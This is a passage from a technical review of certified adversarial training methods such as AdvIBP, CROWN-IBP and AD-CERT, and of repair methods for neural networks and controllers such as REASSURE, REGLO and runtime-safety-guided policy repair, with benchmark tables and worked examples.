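AdvIBP clearly beat equal weights. Its advantage over CROWN-IBP at 8/255 was only 0.37 points, but it also had the lower verified error on each of seven other network designs, with a median of 69.36% against 71.32%. At 2/255 it did much worse than both rival methods. Fan and Li suggest that for small perturbations the IBP loss restricts what the network can learn. The network's error of 40.61% on unaltered images, against 28.48% for CROWN-IBP, fits this explanation.

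The paper's abstract reports a verified error of 6.60% on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, achieved by AdvCROWN-IBP, a variant of AdvIBP that uses CROWN-IBP's tighter bound in place of plain IBP. AdvIBP itself had a verified error of 8.23%, higher than CROWN-IBP's 6.68%.

Some of that deficit came from the verifier's imprecision. With a more precise tool, the verified error on 1,000 of the same MNIST test images was 5.70% for AdvIBP and 6.20% for CROWN-IBP, a difference of five images. A 200-step PGD attack had found errors on 5.85% of the full test set for the CROWN-IBP network. Fan and Li conclude that the AdvIBP network is strictly more robust, because the upper bound on its error is below the lower bound for the CROWN-IBP network. The reasoning is sound, but the two figures come from different sets of images and are very close.

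### Can training do without tuned weights?

Fan and Li say a main advantage of AdvIBP is that it doesn't require tuning weights. But the initial FOSC threshold still needed some tuning. They set it to 0.001 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 0.00001 at 2/255. They suggest choosing it by measuring the FOSC score on a network that has already had adversarial training.

The strongest challenge to the claim came from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*. Their method MTL-IBP minimises

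(1 − α) × attack loss + α × IBP loss,

with a fixed weight α that the researcher tunes. Fan and Li's baseline is the case α = 0.5. With a tuned weight, MTL-IBP reached a verified error of 36.76% at 2/255 and 64.56% at 8/255, against AdvIBP's 51.66% and 66.57%. De Palma and colleagues used a far more precise verifier than IBP, which probably accounts for part of the difference, especially at 2/255.

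A comparison at 8/255 avoids that problem. With equal weights (α = 0.5) and IBP as the verifier, De Palma and colleagues obtained 65.39%, compared with 73.78% for Fan and Li's equal-weight baseline and 66.57% for AdvIBP. They attribute the improvement to newer initialisation and regularisation techniques and to avoiding layer-by-layer training. Equal weights in a better training setup thus slightly outperformed AdvIBP's adaptive weights in the old one, so much of AdvIBP's 7-point gain over the baseline was available without adaptive weights. The comparison used AdvIBP's published results, so it doesn't show whether adaptive weights would help in the new setup.

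The best α also ranged from about 0.5 at 8/255 to between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255. AdvIBP may have done poorly at 2/255 because it weighted the IBP loss far too heavily late in training. De Palma and colleagues found that a closer approximation of the worst-case loss did not always produce a better network, which weakens the argument for bounding that loss from both above and below.

### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

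Researchers now call this field certified training and usually report certified accuracy, which is 100% minus verified error. CTBench, a benchmark that Mao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, retrains the main methods in one library with systematic tuning, but it does not include AdvIBP. In previously published results on MNIST at 0.3, IBP's verified error was 8.15% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best recent methods. After tuning, it was only 2.48% higher.

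The best new results come from AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) introduced in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. It combines the IBP loss with knowledge distillation, training a student network to give the same answers on attacked images as an adversarially trained teacher gives on clean ones. Melis and colleagues could not prove the teachers robust on any of the images they tried within the time limit, whereas the students have the lowest verified errors in the table below. As in the 2019 controller paper, the student replaces a network that the verifier could not handle.

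| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvIBP (Fan and Li) | 51.66 | 66.57 |
| IBP, retuned (Mao and colleagues) | 44.01 | 64.72 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned (Mao and colleagues) | 35.59 | 64.59 |
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 34.92 | 64.16 |

The figures are verified errors in per cent, and all but AdvIBP's come from precise verifiers. Plain IBP with modern tuning now beats AdvIBP's published results at both sizes. At 8/255, the best verified error for a ReLU network has fallen by only 2.4 points since AdvIBP. SortNet, a specialised architecture, has a lower error of 59.61%. Training for provable robustness still reduces accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255, AD-CERT's student labels 53.69% of them correctly, compared with 73.55% for its teacher.

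Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared methods over the whole trade-off between ordinary accuracy and provable robustness, using an automated search with 300 trials per method on each benchmark. At a perturbation size of 8/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP still produced some of the best networks, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large perturbations has stalled. They also found that many settings interact, and that a gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified bound was crucial for the older methods. Fan and Li wanted to eliminate this kind of schedule, and the need for 300 trials shows why, but no automatic rule has yet replaced the search.

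Many published figures also overstate performance somewhat, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, every method had worse results on CIFAR-10.

### From classifiers to controllers

The inequality also holds for a neural controller if the loss measures how badly a run goes, for example how close the car comes to an obstacle. An attack would search for the starting state that leads to the worst run, and a verifier would bound the loss over all starting states. Both must account for the physical model as well as the network, and the physical model must be differentiable for training to use the results.

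IBP itself would be a poor choice of verifier. In the one-variable system from the first section, the next state is x + u. If the controller outputs u = −kx, with k between 0 and 1, states between −r and r lead only to states between −(1 − k)r and (1 − k)r, so k = 1 is best. Interval arithmetic ignores the dependence of u on x and gives a bound of (1 + k)r. This bound is smallest at k = 0, so training on it would produce a controller that does nothing.

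Researchers have therefore trained controllers with bounds that preserve more of the connection. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett's method from the previous section does this with CROWN's reachable sets. Researchers can also prove a property that concerns one step at a time, so that errors cannot build up over a run. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* cites a case study of certified training for "Lyapunov-stable" control. A Lyapunov function is a quantity, like energy, that falls at every step until the system settles. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) combines interval bounds with contraction, the property that nearby runs draw closer over time.

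Researchers have thus applied certified training to controllers, but no published controller appears to use AdvIBP's rule for balancing the two losses. The rule isn't specific to images, because it needs two losses with gradients and a measure of attack strength, and the FOSC formula works as well for a box of starting states as for a box of pixel values.

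## Repairing a network or controller after training

Li's group has also worked on repair, which means changing a trained network to remove a known fault while altering the rest of its behaviour as little as possible. Retraining from scratch may be impossible because the original data is private or lost, and it may spoil behaviour that was fine. The group has used the word "repair" for three problems. Policy repair, the only one of the three that works with the closed loop, changes a controller so that a backup system has to override it less often. A method called REASSURE corrects a network's outputs on given inputs, and another called REGLO makes a network less sensitive to small input changes throughout a region.

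### Learning from a safety controller

*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) pairs a neural controller with a safety controller, a model-based backup that takes over when it predicts a safety violation. At each control step, the system simulates the neural controller some way ahead. If the simulated run is safe, the system uses the neural controller's command. If not, the safety controller checks whether any later commands could still keep the system safe after this one, and substitutes its own command only if none could.

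This protection is slow. In a driving test, the safety controller took 0.39 seconds on average to solve its optimisation problem, while the network took 0.0003 seconds to produce a command. The car needed a new command every 0.03 seconds, so the safety controller was about 13 times too slow for real driving on that computer. Switching back and forth between the two controllers can also make the car weave. Zhou and colleagues therefore define policy repair as finding new weights with which the safety controller leaves the network's commands unchanged as often as possible. (Their printed formula asks for the opposite.)

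Their naive repair runs the two controllers together and records every state with the command the system finally applied. It then trains the network on all the records so far and repeats the process until a batch of runs contains no overrides.

The network then also learns the safety controller's caution. Zhou and colleagues bound the extra cost of the overrides over H steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 per step, by

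ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2,

where ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities of at least one, two and three overrides in a run. They conclude that the cost can grow with the square of H. But a run without overrides costs the same with or without the safety controller, and any other run can cost at most H more. The extra cost therefore never exceeds ε₁H, and the case against naive repair has to rest on the experiments.

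Their second method, minimally deviating repair, is meant to preserve the original policy's style of driving. It starts from safe runs of the naively repaired network and looks for small changes to the states and commands that bring the commands closer to the original network's. The changed runs must still obey the model of the car and stay safe. The network is then trained on these runs, naive repair removes any new overrides, and the cycle repeats until the network stops getting closer to the original. Working with runs solves the problem that similarity to the original depends on the network's weights while safety depends on the states the car visits.

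Zhou and colleagues first tested both methods on mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley. The original network reached the top in 83.8 steps on average but always arrived above the speed limit they had added. Both repaired networks met the limit, taking 89.3 steps after naive repair and 84.9 after minimal repair.

In the driving test, a simulated car skidded on a frictionless patch in a roundabout and had to return to its lane within five seconds. The safety controller had only an approximate model of the car.

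| Controller | Average distance from lane centre | Lowest speed | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no skid | 0.27 m | 7.1 m/s | 396 |
| Original | 1.7 m | 5.2 m/s | 420 |
| Original with safety controller | 0.81 m | 1.2 m/s | 454 |
| Naive repair | 1.1 m | 2.4 m/s | 440 |
| Minimal repair | 0.63 m | 5.2 m/s | 413 |

Minimal repair kept the car closer to the centre than the safety controller did and avoided most of the braking. When Zhou and colleagues removed the slippery patch, the minimally repaired network kept the car in the lane, while the naively repaired one still steered inwards at that spot and briefly left the lane.

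Neither method proves the repaired network safe, since both stop when a batch of sampled runs contains no overrides. In the driving test a batch was ten runs, so a network that needed an override in 10% of its runs would pass about 35% of the time. The owner can keep the safety controller as a backup, in which case repair mainly makes the overrides rarer.

### Patching one linear region

REASSURE, the method in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021), does come with proofs, but they cover only the network. It repairs ReLU networks, in which each neuron is either on (positive) or off (zero) for a given input. A linear region is the set of inputs that share the same pattern of on and off neurons. Within it, the network computes a single affine function, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. REASSURE can therefore correct a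 fault at one input across the whole region by adding one affine patch p(x) to the network's output. It uses a linear program to find the patch that meets the requirement everywhere in the region with the smallest maximum change.

An affine function extends over the whole input space, so a second component, the support network, has to confine the patch. Suppose the region has n boundaries, and its inputs satisfy aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ for each boundary i. For each one, REASSURE computes

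sᵢ(x) = ReLU(γ(bᵢ − aᵢ·x) + 1) − ReLU(γ(bᵢ − aᵢ·x)),

which is 1 on the inner side and falls to 0 on the outer side. The slope parameter γ sets how quickly it falls. The support network combines the boundaries into

g(x) = ReLU(s₁ + … + sₙ − n + 1),

which is 1 inside the region and 0 wherever any sᵢ is 0. The repaired network adds

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K g(x) − K)

to the original output, where K is the largest size of p over all allowed inputs. Inside the region g is 1, and h equals p. Where g is 0, both terms vanish and the output stays as it was.

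Fu and Li illustrate this with a network that adds two neurons, ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1). Its inputs lie between 0 and 1, and its output must lie in [0, 2]. Where both neurons are on, the network computes f = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. This region has four corners, and because f and the patch are both affine, checking the corners is enough. The patch −x₁/2 − x₂ + 1/2 works:

| Corner | Original output | Patch | Repaired output |
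|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The output at (1, 1) has to fall by at least 1, so no patch could have a smaller maximum change. The preprint's last revision, from July 2022, prints a different patch, −x₁/2 − x₂/2, which fails because it gives −0.3 at (0.2, 0.4). The error affects only the example, since the linear program would reject this patch.

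Fu and Li prove four properties:

- **Soundness:** the repaired network meets the requirement throughout the region.
- **Completeness:** a suitable patch always exists, because it can cancel the network's own affine function and leave a permitted constant.
- **Locality:** an input outside the region keeps its old output once γ is large enough.
- **Minimality:** for large enough γ, no repair that remains linear on the region has a smaller maximum change.

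All four require a ReLU network and a single consistent requirement for the region.

In their most relevant test, the network advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. REASSURE fixed all 87 faulty linear regions in 2.5 seconds, and accuracy went from 97.9% to 97.8%. With the rival method PRDNN, accuracy after the repair was 85.6%. PRDNN, which Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) introduced in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, makes two copies of the network. One copy determines which neurons are on, and the other calculates the output. Changing one layer of the second copy doesn't affect which neurons are on, so a linear program can find the smallest change that makes the repair. But that change affects every region that uses the layer. Unlike REASSURE, which keeps the output continuous, PRDNN can also make the output jump at the border between two regions. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023)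 rule it out for robot control for this reason in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*.

### The price of a local patch

The strongest criticism of REASSURE comes from the group that developed PRDNN. In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) call REASSURE unsound when two inputs in the same region have conflicting requirements, because the tool returns an incorrect network without reporting the conflict. Fu and Li's theorems don't cover that case, so the fault is more in the tool than in the mathematics, but a user who trusted the output would still be misled.

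Tao and colleagues also found that REASSURE's repairs did not carry over to similar inputs. They repaired a small MNIST classifier on 100 images with added fog, then tested it on 9,000 other foggy images. Their own method, APRNN, raised accuracy on these by 31.5 points and lowered it on ordinary images by 1.3 points. REASSURE changed neither figure, and neither did a lookup table of the right answers for the 100 images. An image has 784 pixels, and another foggy digit almost never falls in the same linear region as a repaired one. Repairing 500 regions of a larger classifier with REASSURE multiplied its number of parameters by 2,117.

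These results matter less for a small controller. By Tao and colleagues' formula, each patch would add 165 parameters to a network the size of the 2019 car controller, which has 521. That controller has only three inputs, so each of its linear regions should also cover a larger share of the states the car visits.

A steep edge is a more serious problem for control. In the worked example, the patch is −0.75 at the corner (0.5, 1) and must return to zero just outside the region. With γ = 10, it returns to zero along the top edge between x₁ = 0.5 and x₁ = 0.46, which raises the network's steepest slope from about 3.2 to 22.4. With γ = 100, the slope reaches about 224. Keeping the patch local therefore raises the Lipschitz constant, which the 2019 distillation method lowers. At γ = 10 the slope is seven times as steep, so ReachNN would need about seven times as many grid points per side, or about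 50 times as many samples for two state variables.

A lower γ avoids this but makes the repair less local. With γ = 1, the steepest slope falls to 2.5, lower than before the repair, but along the top edge the patch changes outputs as far out as x₁ = 0.2. These figures are inferences from the formulas, and no experiment here measured the effect on a reachability tool. A patch that is already zero at the region's border needs no steep edge.

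Majd and colleagues' experiments on a prosthetic leg are consistent with this. Their network reads motion sensors on the leg and sets the ankle angle. When they required the angle to stay below a fixed limit, REASSURE corrected 97% of the faulty test samples and created no new faults. When they instead limited how fast the angle could change, it corrected only 19% and made 85% of the previously safe samples faulty. Steep patch edges are a plausible cause, though Majd and colleagues did not test this. Their own method, which adjusts the weights of one layer, corrected 98% of the faulty samples in the second test and made 0.2% of the safe samples faulty. It guarantees correct outputs only on the samples used for the repair.

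Later methods change the existing weights instead of adding patches. APRNN can edit several layers and repaired 24 five-dimensional boxes of inputs to an aircraft collision-avoidance network in 56 seconds. But it has to list every corner of a box, and a 16-dimensional box has 65,536. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProRepair, which doesn't need to list the corners. ProRepair finds an input that badly violates the requirement, edits the network's early layers to correct the violation there, and uses a verifier to check whether the whole region is now correct. If it isn't, ProRepair splits the region and tries again. It repaired all 36 networks that violated a safety property, whereas the best earlier method repaired 8.

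### Reducing sensitivity over a region

*REGLO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses steepness directly by repairing violations of global robustness, which requires that an allowed change to any input in a region not change the output by more than ε. The 2021 classifiers aimed for local robustness, which concerns the surroundings of one input at a time.

If the output changes by 0.6 when the input moves by 0.1, the slope must be at least 6 somewhere between the two inputs. Every violation therefore involves a steep slope, so REGLO can look for single steep points instead of searching for pairs of inputs. A steep slope does not guarantee a violation, because the steep stretch may be too short to cause one. In a ReLU network the slope is constant within each linear region, and an exact solver can list all the regions that are too steep. For larger networks, Fu and colleagues use random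 sampling instead.

REGLO then changes only the last layer's weights θ, which leaves the borders of the linear regions where they were. For each steep region, a verifier bounds how far the values entering the last layer can move when the input changes. Calling such a movement Δz, REGLO finds the smallest weight change Δθ for which

‖(θ + Δθ)Δz‖ ≤ ε

for every Δz within the bounds. This is a convex problem, so any local optimum is the best solution. A solution always exists, because Δθ = −θ makes the output constant, though such a network would be useless. The change can also make other regions too steep, so REGLO repeats the search until the solver finds none. At that point the ReLU network provably satisfies the property everywhere in the chosen input region.

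The repaired networks satisfied their properties on three small security datasets with 7 to 25 input features, and repair took between 3 seconds and 9 minutes. VGRP, a method that trains classifiers to satisfy such properties, needed more than two hours on two of the datasets and did not finish within 24 hours on the third.

Elsewhere, Fu and colleagues repaired only 30 sampled areas, and the proof did not extend to the whole region. One network predicted credit risk, and changing only a person's age was supposed to change its output by at most 0.01. Attacks found violations in 75.5% of sampled cases before repair and in none afterwards, while accuracy fell from 76.6% to 75.6%. But the verifier could prove only that the output changed by at most 0.29. For traffic signs, the target was 0.5, and the proved bounds fell from over 230 to between 2.3 and 7.6. Repair greatly improved empirical robustness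 and the bounds, but the stated property remained unproved.

The paper's summary of the credit results reports an accuracy drop of less than 0.9%, but when the repair targeted ages 25 to 54, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 69.3%. About 70% of the people in this dataset are good risks, so a network that approved everyone would be about as accurate as the repaired one.

### From a correct output to a safe run

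Like distillation, REGLO pushes a network towards gentler slopes, but Fu and colleagues tested it only on classifiers. Neither REGLO nor REASSURE accounts for the closed loop.

In the one-variable system from the first section, the next state is x + u. If x must stay between −1 and 1, an engineer might require the controller never to push outwards when x is 0.9 or more, and a repair could guarantee this for every such state. But if the controller outputs 0.5 at x = 0.8, the system still jumps to 1.3, so meeting this requirement isn't enough to keep x in range. A repair can also send the system into states it never visited before, where the network may have other faults. Proving the closed loop safe therefore requires running a reachability tool on the repaired controller, including any patches and their steep edges.

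In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2025), Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger repair a controller using its behaviour in the closed loop. The controller comes with a certificate, a second network that is supposed to show that runs are safe or stable, much as a Lyapunov function does. A monitor checks the running system for behaviour that violates the safety property or the certificate's conditions, and both networks then train on the violations. Like policy repair, this method learns from whole runs. It doesn't need a model of the physical system, but without one the repaired controller can't be verified, and the evidence for its safety is a higher share of safe runs.
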